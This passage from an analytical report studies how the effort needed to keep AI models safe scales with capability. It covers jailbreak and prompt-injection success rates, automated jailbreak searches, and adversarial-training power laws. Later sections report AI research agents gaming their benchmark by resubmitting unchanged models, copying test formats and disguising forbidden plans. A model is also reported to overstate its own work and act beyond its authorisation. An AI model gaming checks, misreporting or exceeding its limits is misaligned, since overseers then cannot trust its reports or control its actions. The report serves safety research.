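| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

The test exaggerates the improvement between generations. Attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. The GPT-6 models also had an advantage on half the prompts, because OpenAI had trained them on data generated by the attacker that wrote those prompts. OpenAI kept the attacker that wrote the other half out of training.

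Still, the pattern fits AISI's view that effort matters more than capability. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but refused no more of the attacks in three of the five rows and only slightly more in the cyber row. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for GPT-5.6 the company concentrated on the classifiers and other systems around the model, and for Astra it invested more in training the model itself. Refusal rates without those surrounding systems rose sharply only after that investment.

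GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, is about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of medical questions for clinicians, scoring 60.8 to Sol's 60.5. But Luna refused 73.8 percent of the high-risk biology attacks, while Sol refused 5.8 percent. Part of that gain may come from excessive caution, since OpenAI says Luna may also refuse legitimate requests more often.

Within the GPT-6 family, however, capability may improve robustness. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for all three models, and Astra, the most capable, refused the most attacks in every row. On high-risk biology requests, attacks got past Luna 26 percent of the time, Sol 14 percent and Astra 3 percent. Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety-trained chat models, where larger models were more robust. The low correlation in AISI's data could hide such an effect if differences in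 effort between companies are much larger. But OpenAI doesn't say how much safety training each model received, so Astra may have refused more attacks because it had more of that training.

The results for Claude Opus 5 are also mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as substantially more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 handled harmful requests about as well as Opus 4.8 but resisted prompt injection much better. Any explanation based on a general effect of capability would have to account for why only one of the two improved.

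### Prompt injection over repeated attempts

Success rates for prompt injection are easier to compare over time than expert hours because testers can use the same attacks on old and new models. To test Astra, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, aimed at agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

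If every scenario were equally hard, that drop would mean an attacker needed about 3.5 times as many attempts against Astra to reach the same success rate. The true factor is probably larger, because scenarios vary in difficulty, which makes the success rate rise more slowly with repeated attempts.

Astra improved more against GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. The share of GPT-Red's prompt injections resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. The GPT-Red and Gray Swan figures use different units, but the larger gain against GPT-Red is consistent with defenses working best against attacks like those in training.

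Anthropic's models also improved on a Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so this doesn't establish that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra. In Anthropic's own tests of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real ones, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent.

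VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63.0 percent with 100. It labels only the first figure as a coding result, so the two may come from different tests. If they come from the same one, the scenarios must vary a good deal in difficulty, because a 4.7 percent chance on every attempt in every scenario would give about 99 percent success after 100 attempts.

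Few developers publish enough data to extend these comparisons. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not include how attack success changed with repeated attempts, and Google described Gemini 3 only as better than its earlier models, without giving absolute attack success rates.

### The changing value of an expert hour

The amount an expert can do in an hour also changes as testers improve. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks. Many of OpenAI's outside testers have worked on several launches, which OpenAI says helps them learn its policies and safeguards and refine their methods.

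Once an expert publishes an attack, the next person may need only minutes to break the same system, as with the first of AISI's two systems. The developer can restore the longer time by blocking that attack, so the hours needed to break a system can fall and rise again without any change to the model.

Hours from different people also can't simply be added together. According to VentureBeat, more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of about 12 hours each. Many of those hours probably went into learning the same basic facts about the system. A specialist may also find something in 12 hours that 400 less experienced people would miss.

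Automation is further changing how effort is measured, because some of the search for jailbreaks is now counted in GPU-hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 says the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in that model. A GPU-hour here is an hour of work by an A100, an older AI chip, so a single A100 would have needed about 80 years. For Astra, OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of the search. It says newer automated attackers such as GPT-Red get more out of the same compute, so the same number of GPU-hours can represent attacks of different strength.

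One could correct expert hours for the attackers' speed, as economists correct prices for inflation. Suppose AI tools let an expert work three times as fast in 2026 as in 2025. A system that takes six hours to break in 2026 would have taken 18 hours with 2025 methods. The recorded time would have fallen slightly from AISI's seven hours, even though the defense had become more than twice as hard to break.

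AISI could estimate the correction by keeping a copy of an old system, with its original defenses, and timing how long experts take to break it each year. The experts would have to be new to that system and could not use published attacks on it. If the old system took seven hours to break in the first year and two in the next, attackers would have become 3.5 times as fast, and AISI could adjust its times for newer systems accordingly.

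The uncorrected hours would still matter for risk, because real attackers get the new tools too. If attackers become 3.5 times as fast, a developer has to make its system 3.5 times as hard to break to keep them out for the same seven hours, even if its model is no more capable.

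## What safety training has cost in compute and lost performance

The expert hours needed to break a system depend heavily on how much its developer spent on defenses, which developers seldom disclose. Some publish the compute used in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a model trained on general text into a usable assistant. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, increased its post-training compute from 0.2 percent of pretraining compute to more than 10 percent within about a year, but most of the increase went toward improving reasoning. Safety training can also make a model less capable. However, AI systems have begun to do some kinds of safety research for a few dollars an hour.

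### InstructGPT

The clearest early figures are for InstructGPT, which is OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training on example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning from human feedback took 60, so the two stages together used about 1.8 percent as much compute as pretraining.

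Most of this compute went into making the model helpful. The training helped users more than making GPT-3 100 times larger would have, but its effect on safety was mixed. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about as much without that instruction, and much more when asked for toxic text. It showed no less social bias than GPT-3 in tests. The 1.8 percent is therefore the compute used to train a model to follow instructions, including some harmful ones.

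### Post-training compute since then

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $10,000 at the report's rental price of $2 an hour. The figure is low partly because V3 got its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, whose own training is probably not included in the 5,000 hours.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1 from the V3 base model took two runs on 512 GPUs, about 198 hours for a first version and 80 hours for the final one. Producing fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, for a total of about 147,000. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of pretraining compute. If that refers to the original V3 pretraining run, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times the figure for V3's post-training.

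Not all smaller developers have followed. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that cost about €500,000 to train in total, with only about 4,000 GPU-hours used for fine-tuning and alignment.

| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 64.9 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
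| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | same run as V3 | about 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | V3 run, with further training | over 266,000 GPU-hours | over 10% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | about 235,000 GPU-hours | about 4,000 GPU-hours | 1.7% |

These shares depend on the unit used to measure compute. Post-training uses chips inefficiently because much of the time goes to generating text and waiting for other steps to finish. Measured in FLOP, EngGPT2's post-training was only about 0.65 percent of its pretraining.

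The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute also depends on who did the pretraining. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records about 18,000 GPU-hours of post-training and 35,000 of pretraining, a ratio of about one half. But the model's developers started from an existing model, so someone else had already done most of the pretraining.

Most of these totals leave out experiments and failed runs. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, and *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the whole process at about nine days. The omission is much larger at company level. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing. The figures for two Chinese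 companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent, though MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its video models.

If post-training makes up a tenth of the cost of a final training run, and the final run makes up a tenth of research spending, post-training accounts for only 1 percent of research spending. A company's safety experiments could easily cost more than the safety training of its released models.

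### Why these figures can't stand for safety training

Much of the rise in post-training compute comes from a change in how developers make models more capable. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, leading developers have made little progress in scaling pretraining and have turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning has scaled. It thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

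DeepSeek said it enlarged its budget because too little post-training had held open models back on hard tasks. For V3.2, it first trained specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and online search, and used them to produce training data. It then combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning. R1's last stage was similar, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes it as serving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

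When one training run serves several purposes, its total compute doesn't show how much each purpose required. A developer could measure the compute used for safety by training the model twice, with and without the safety examples, until both versions reached the same reasoning scores. If the version with safety examples took 100,000 GPU-hours and the other took 97,000, the safety training would account for the extra 3,000. The developer would still have to check how safe the first version was, because a small difference might mean that the safety training had achieved little.

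The cost breakdowns for DeepSeek-V3, EngGPT2 and the Indic model have no separate entry for safety, and Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. OpenAI did report using more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated jailbreak searches on GPT-5.6, but that figure covers testing rather than training.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a research paper, does cost an alignment stage separately. Its method adds short written reflections to the training text so that alignment starts during pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports two sizes:

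| Parameters | Pretraining (GPU-hours) | Alignment stage (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 790 | 220 | 28% |
| 3 billion | 6,300 | 1,900 | 30% |

The slope between these two points on log-log axes is about 1.04, so alignment compute grew almost exactly in proportion to pretraining compute. But the researchers chose that proportion by giving the alignment stage about 29 percent as many training steps as pretraining in both cases, and nobody tested whether the larger model needed that many. The researchers also say the overhead comes from their implementation, which used much of its compute on padding, the blank filler that brings documents to equal length. The reflections make up only about 0.55 percent of the training mixture.

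*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and concludes that post-training may systematically weaken safety, as may training on another model's outputs. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that Tulu 3 became easier to jailbreak in the later stages of its training. Size alone didn't determine how the 32 models ranked on safety, since the top three included both the 20-billion and the 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS.

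### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to do the research for which it pledged 20 percent of its secured compute over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never came close to getting that much. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

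Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but according to one source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI apparently never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the last year.

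The pledge referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's computing as it grew. If capacity doubled every year, for example, 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year would be 2.5 percent of capacity after one year and about 0.6 percent after three. A fixed budget like this would be enough only if the compute needed for safety did not rise with capability.

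Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the spending would have shown little about the safety of its products at the time, since the team worked on systems that didn't yet exist.

### Lost performance by model size

Safety training may also lower a model's performance, a loss called the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues first studied it in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Their work and a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues found that alignment reduced the abilities of small models but not larger ones. If that were still true, the tax would shrink as models became more capable.

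InstructGPT lost some performance despite the size of its largest version. With ordinary reinforcement learning, its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI then mixed some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This reduced the losses on every test and turned one into a gain, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days is for the version trained with this mixture, so it includes the extra compute OpenAI used to reduce the loss of performance.

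One result fits the early pattern. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT models generally did better than GPT-3 models of the same size, but a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained with the mixture did slightly worse.

Recovering even a small loss in performance can take a lot of compute. Suppose that ten times as much training compute raises a model's benchmark score by 10 points. A developer whose safety training lowers the score by 2 points would then need 10^0.2, or about 1.6 times, as much compute to recover them. That 60 percent increase is far more than the 1.8 percent that InstructGPT's training took.

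### The tax on reasoning models

Newer experiments found that safety training lowers the performance of models that reason before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) took models whose reasoning training had made them more willing to answer harmful requests and gave them safety training with one of two datasets. SafeChain contains answers, with reasoning, generated by a version of DeepSeek-R1, while DirectRefusal teaches the model to refuse outright.

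Training on the safety dataset SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks. Training on another, DirectRefusal, reduced harmful answers further but lowered reasoning accuracy more. The researchers suspected that safety examples would lower accuracy less if they resembled a model's own writing, which could have favored a DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain. But safety training also reduced harmful answers less in that model than in the others.

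These results show a trade-off between safety and ability within a model, so they don't contradict the finding that larger models lose less. Part of the tax may come from the order of training. In *Safety Tax*, the safety training came after the reasoning training and could overwrite some of what the model had learned. DeepSeek combined the two kinds of training in V3.2 partly to avoid this kind of forgetting. If combining them works as well for safety as for reasoning, much of the tax would come from a training method that developers can change.

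*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reviews other remedies researchers are trying, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning, using shorter reasoning in the safety examples, and choosing examples that draw out safety knowledge the model already has. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes training on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that software can check.

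*SAVeR²* also defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score between the start and the end of safety training. If the score stays level or rises, the tax is zero. This definition is clear for one model, but comparing models also requires knowing how safe each one became. Suppose safety training cuts a small model's harmful answers from 40 to 5 percent and lowers its reasoning score by 3 points, while it cuts a large model's harmful answers from 40 to 20 percent and lowers its score by 1 point. The large model's tax is smaller, but its safety also improved less. A fair comparison would require training both models until 5 percent of their answers were harmful, then measuring how far each score fell.

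Reasoning scores also don't capture some of the performance lost to safety training, because a model that refuses harmless questions is less useful but can still do well in mathematics. Separate classifiers don't change the model's own abilities, but they use additional compute whenever they run.

### AI researchers at $4 an hour

More capable models could also make safety work cheaper by doing some of it themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that fine-tunes other models, with very little human help, to reduce problems such as political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). A few months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested automated researchers on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and compared them with people.

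A team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, using small target models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trained the target for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents could study one another's results before trying again. The rules barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly lowered the target's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

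The main measure was how much of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score a method closed. A model that improves from 60 to 90 percent, for example, has closed 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that fails to improve on just one benchmark scores zero overall.

For all ten problems, the agents' top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains varied a lot. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. On sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 percent in runs that tested which of its parts mattered.

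The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. They had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead was luck.

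### What the AI researchers cost

An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, while one person's idea cost up to $1,200. Running the five agents for the full 48 hours cost at most $960 per problem. About 150 training runs of half an hour each add 75 GPU-hours. These figures exclude pay for the people who built the system and checked the benchmarks, which may well have been the largest expense.

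Chen and colleagues also tried larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, this time on all ten problems at once. At $4 an hour per agent, the fees came to about $8,100 per model, compared with up to $9,600 for ten separate runs on the small models. The fees therefore didn't clearly rise with model size. But training larger models takes more compute, and Chen and colleagues scored them differently, so we can't tell whether the large and small models became equally safe.

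In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 training datasets. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent. For comparison, developers used about 300,000 pairs of answers to train Tulu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat.

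This overstates the saving. The early version of Opus had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten problems, while full production training has to deal with many others. The score comes from Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to make it misbehave, and Sonnet used the same kind of test to choose its data.

### How far the saving extends

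A monitor caught the AI research agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In two thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt, but they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Agents that tried harder would require better monitoring, which would reduce the savings.

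The experiments were also cheap because each one was short. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each of the 150 attempts took two days on 64 GPUs instead of half an hour on one, the total would rise from 75 to about 460,000 GPU-hours, well above the lower limit of 266,000 calculated for all of DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training. The fees for the AI researchers would then be a small part of the total cost.

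AI systems that do research can speed up capability work too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models can help alignment research as much as they already help to develop their successors. Chen and colleagues worry that models may help alignment research less, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, safety research would still fall behind capability work even as it got cheaper.

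Some safety work has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people struggle to judge the results of many alignment research tasks, so AIs doing this research could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing failures that existing tests can measure. If a developer used AIs for research that those tests can't measure and trusted the results too readily, its safety effort could fall below the requirement curve without anyone knowing.

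## From the measurements to the requirement curve

Nobody has measured the requirement curve E(C, r) directly, so any estimate of its shape has to come from experiments that measured something else.

| Case | Stand-in for capability | Unit of effort | Range covered | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust image classifiers | none, the task stays the same | defender's training FLOP | up to about 10^21 FLOP | effort rises steeply as the tolerated error falls |
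| Adversarial training, Howe and colleagues | parameters | attack and defense FLOP | 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters | larger models take a larger share of pretraining compute to attack |
| Jailbreaks of chat models, Ehghaghi and colleagues | parameters | attack FLOP | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | up 20-fold with one attack, 2.8-fold with another |
| Repeated attempts | none, one model per curve | attempts | 1 to 10,000 | success keeps rising |
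| Many-shot jailbreaking | parameters | examples in the prompt | up to 256 examples | larger models need fewer in some tests |
| Poisoned pretraining data | parameters | poisoned documents | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | about flat |
| Models attacking models | MMLU-Pro score | attack success rate | over 500 pairs | success drops once the target is ahead |
| Oversight games | Elo rating | overseer's win rate | 274 points | depends on the game |
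| Longer reasoning | none, the model stays the same | human attempts per success | five levels | roughly doubles |
| Screening classifiers | none, the defense changes | classifier compute | four designs | down from 100 to 3.5 |
| Expert testing, UK AI Security Institute | release date, GPQA score | expert hours | 10 minutes to over 7 hours | up 40-fold over time, weak link with GPQA |
| Post-training | none, purposes are mixed | GPU-hours | 0.2 to over 10 percent of pretraining | up, mostly to improve reasoning |

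Most of these units measure what attackers do, and five of the twelve rows include no proxy for capability. Where model size varied, the results differ by attack. Larger models took more compute to jailbreak, but poisoning them took about the same number of documents, and attacks that put many examples in a long prompt sometimes needed fewer examples. Averaging these slopes would mean little, because the attacks exploit different weaknesses.

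### Required effort from attack and defense slopes

The adversarial-training data come closest to giving an equation for required effort. When Howe and colleagues plotted attack compute against defense compute on log-log axes, they got a rising line for each model size. If the line is straight, it is a power law:

A = k(C) · E^s

E is the compute the developer uses for adversarial training, and A is the attack compute at which the success rate reaches a chosen level, such as 2 percent. The exponent s is the slope, and k(C) sets the height of the line for a model of capability C. If attackers can afford A, the developer needs

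E = (A / k(C))^(1/s)

Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1. With an illustrative slope of s = 0.5, the exponent 1/s is 2. Suppose attackers can use ten times as much compute with each generation of models. If k stays constant, A/k rises tenfold and required effort rises 100-fold. If k triples, A/k rises by a factor of 3.3 and required effort by a factor of 11. If k grows tenfold, required effort stays the same.

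| Growth of k per generation | Change in required effort, s = 0.5 | Change in required effort, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 times as much | 13 times as much |
| 3-fold | 11 times as much | 3.8 times as much |
| 10-fold | no change | no change |
| 30-fold | one ninth | about three tenths |

Suppose adversarial training starts at 1 percent of a developer's training compute, and that total also grows tenfold per generation. With k constant, adversarial training would need 10 percent of the total after one generation and all of it after two. With k tripling, it would need only 1.2 percent after two generations.

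If the compute available to attackers grows as C^m and k grows as C^g, the formula also gives the elasticity of required effort, (m − g)/s. This has the same form as θ/α in the racing model of Jensen and colleagues. Here s takes the place of α, and θ becomes m − g, the margin by which attackers' resources grow faster than the robustness that comes with capability. Whether the curve rises or falls depends on m and g, while s affects only how steep it is.

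Researchers know k(C) only for small models, the largest with about 12 billion parameters, and mostly for tasks such as sorting spam. k(C) also depends on the attack. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the compute needed for a jailbreak rose 20-fold with GCG and 2.8-fold with ready-made templates. If those factors stand in for the growth of k, and attackers gain tenfold over the same step, required effort falls to a quarter in the first case and rises 13-fold in the second. The substitution is rough, because nobody gave these models adversarial training in measured steps, but it shows that the requirement curve for the same two models can fall or rise steeply depending on the attack. The rising figure is more relevant because attackers would choose the templates.

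Attackers can also search for a jailbreak on a small model and use it on a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues took strings that GCG had found against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which is 16 times larger. (Their description of the method names a different source model.) The strings worked on 15 percent of requests, and longer searches soon stopped helping. Attacking the larger model this way therefore takes little extra compute, but succeeding on more than 15 percent of requests requires another method.

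### Whether defense wins in the long run

Howe and colleagues think defense could win in the long run, because their lines move up and to the left as models grow. In the formula, attacking takes more compute than defending when k(C) is greater than E^(1−s). With s = 0.5, k would have to grow more than 3.2-fold (the square root of 10) for every tenfold rise in defense compute. The published lines are not clear enough evidence of such fast growth to extrapolate from.

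However, a developer may not need attacks to take more compute than the defense. Few attackers have nearly as much compute as a leading AI company, so the company may still be able to afford a defense that uses 1,000 times as much compute as an attack. The developer needs k to keep pace with attackers' resources. Required effort could therefore stay level even if attacking always took less compute than defending.

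Ehghaghi and colleagues are less hopeful, because increasing model size gave so little protection against template attacks. Howe and colleagues themselves mention a worrying precedent in reinforcement learning, where simple attacks still defeat some systems that perform better than any human.

Ehghaghi and colleagues offer defenders one reason for optimism, which comes from computer security. Engineers there rate a system by its work factor, the computation an attacker needs to break it, and compare that with what a break-in is worth. A developer can stop a profit-seeking attacker by making the attack cost more than it would earn. But bigger models are worth more to attackers, as Gleave noted, so the A they can afford would grow with capability even if computing power never got cheaper. The value of m therefore depends partly on attackers' motives, which experiments on models can't measure.

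The UK AI Security Institute takes no position on what will happen in the long run and says its *Frontier AI Trends Report* should not be read as a forecast.

### When each success does more harm

All of these calculations hold the attack success rate constant. But if each successful attack does ten times as much harm and the number of attacks stays the same, the success rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was, say from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, to keep expected harm constant.

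The extra effort this takes depends on how the attack success rate grows with attack compute. Howe and colleagues found that, at low success rates, the relationship is roughly a power law. If its exponent is 1, cutting the success rate to a tenth means making the model robust enough that attackers need ten times as much compute to reach the old rate. A tenfold increase in harm then has the same effect as another tenfold increase in attackers' resources, and k would have to grow 100-fold per generation, instead of tenfold, to keep the required effort constant.

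| Growth of k per generation | Effort at a fixed success rate | Effort at fixed expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 3-fold | 11 times as much | about 1,100 times as much |
| 10-fold | no change | 100 times as much |
| 100-fold | one hundredth | no change |

These figures, which again use s = 0.5, show how badly a fixed success rate could mislead a developer who expects its models to become more dangerous when misused.

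Some evidence suggests that harm per success is growing. The UK AI Security Institute found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible virology protocol when they used leading AI models, compared with people who used only the internet. Jailbreaking a model that can't provide this help gives an attacker much less. But a feasible written protocol is only one step toward causing harm, so the figure doesn't measure the growth in harm itself.

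The tighter target also doesn't apply to every subject. A jailbroken model that writes insults probably does about as much damage as its predecessor did. So a developer could tighten the target only for a few dangerous subjects, as companies already do with their classifiers, and avoid much of the cost. Better AI may also help society limit the damage, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

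### Three curves through two points

Even perfect measurements of required effort wouldn't determine the curve if there were only two of them. Suppose effort is 1 at capability 1 and 4 at capability 2. A straight line, a power law and an exponential all pass through both points:

| Curve | Effort at C = 2 | Effort at C = 4 | Effort at C = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 3C − 2 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Power law, C^2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
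| Exponential, 4^(C−1) | 4 | 64 | 16,384 |

A third measurement at C = 4 could identify the exponential fairly easily, but it would have to be accurate to within about 25 percent to distinguish the line from the power law. Chance alone could change the expert times behind the 40-fold rise by much more than that. More measurements help only if they are far enough apart, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range.

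Whether the curve is exponential or a power law also depends on the scale used for capability. Suppose each generation of models uses ten times the training compute of the last, and required effort doubles each time. Effort then grows exponentially with the number of generations, but follows a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.3. Readers therefore need to know how capability is measured to interpret a warning that required effort is "exponential".

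Parameter count is a particularly awkward choice. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a framework for such measurements and reports the first ones with a plan registered in advance. It calls parameter count ambiguous because efficient training increases parameters and training text in equal proportion. Training compute then grows as the square of the parameter count, so an elasticity measured against compute is half the one measured against parameters. Other features also change with size. Howe and colleagues note that many-shot attacks may work better on models with long context windows because more examples fit, or because those models are more susceptible.

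Larger models in the same family are usually more capable, so comparing them by parameter count can at least show the direction of a trend, though not its slope.

### From what developers spent to what they needed

Records of safety spending don't trace the requirement curve, but they can put limits on it when someone also reports whether the spending was enough. If a model met its risk target, the requirement was no more than the developer spent, and if it missed the target, the requirement was higher. Every developer whose safeguards the UK AI Security Institute tested missed the strict target of having no universal jailbreak that experts can find, so each had spent too little or spent it badly. Those results give a useful lower limit only where the amount spent is public, and most of these amounts are not.

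Whether a defense is enough also depends on which attacks the testers know. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who designed attacks for each of 12 recent defenses and broke through more than 90 percent of the time. The original tests had reported attack success rates close to zero. The effort that stops known attacks is therefore only a lower bound on the effort needed. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not use specially designed attacks in their own experiments. Still, real attackers have limited skill and time, and the developer of a closed model can respond when a new attack appears. For such a developer, the requirement is closer to yearly maintenance than to stopping every possible attack in advance.

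Comparisons between deployed models are also biased because developers defend harder where they see danger. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes attacks that try to extract a model's hidden reasoning so that someone can train a copy on it. After OpenAI strengthened its protections, the attacks' average success rate fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. On a plot of robustness against capability, this drop would look like a large benefit of capability, although most of it surely came from work on this one problem. Comparing models from one family with the same training recipe, such as GPT-6, reduces this bias.

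New methods complicate comparisons over time. Anthropic cut the compute its classifiers use by a factor of about 29, which lowers the whole curve but doesn't show how steep it is. If required effort rose 11-fold per generation, the increase would cancel that saving in about a generation and a half. But researchers may keep finding savings of that size, and a developer cares more about the total effort required than about how fast it would grow under a fixed method.

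### A model's own conduct

Nearly all of these measurements concern outsiders who try to misuse or trick a model. A model can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it, by exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of such misbehavior.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at completing hard tasks from start to finish. But in internal tests, it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model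 had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task hits obstacles. The persistence that helps an agent finish a difficult job may also lead it to exceed the limits its user set. If so, staying within those limits has its own alignment tax, which could grow as models take on longer jobs. The news reports give no test scores, so we can't tell how large the trade-off was.

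The next table compares changes in resistance to attackers with changes in conduct over OpenAI's recent releases.

| Change of model | Resistance to attackers | The model's own conduct |
|---|---|---|
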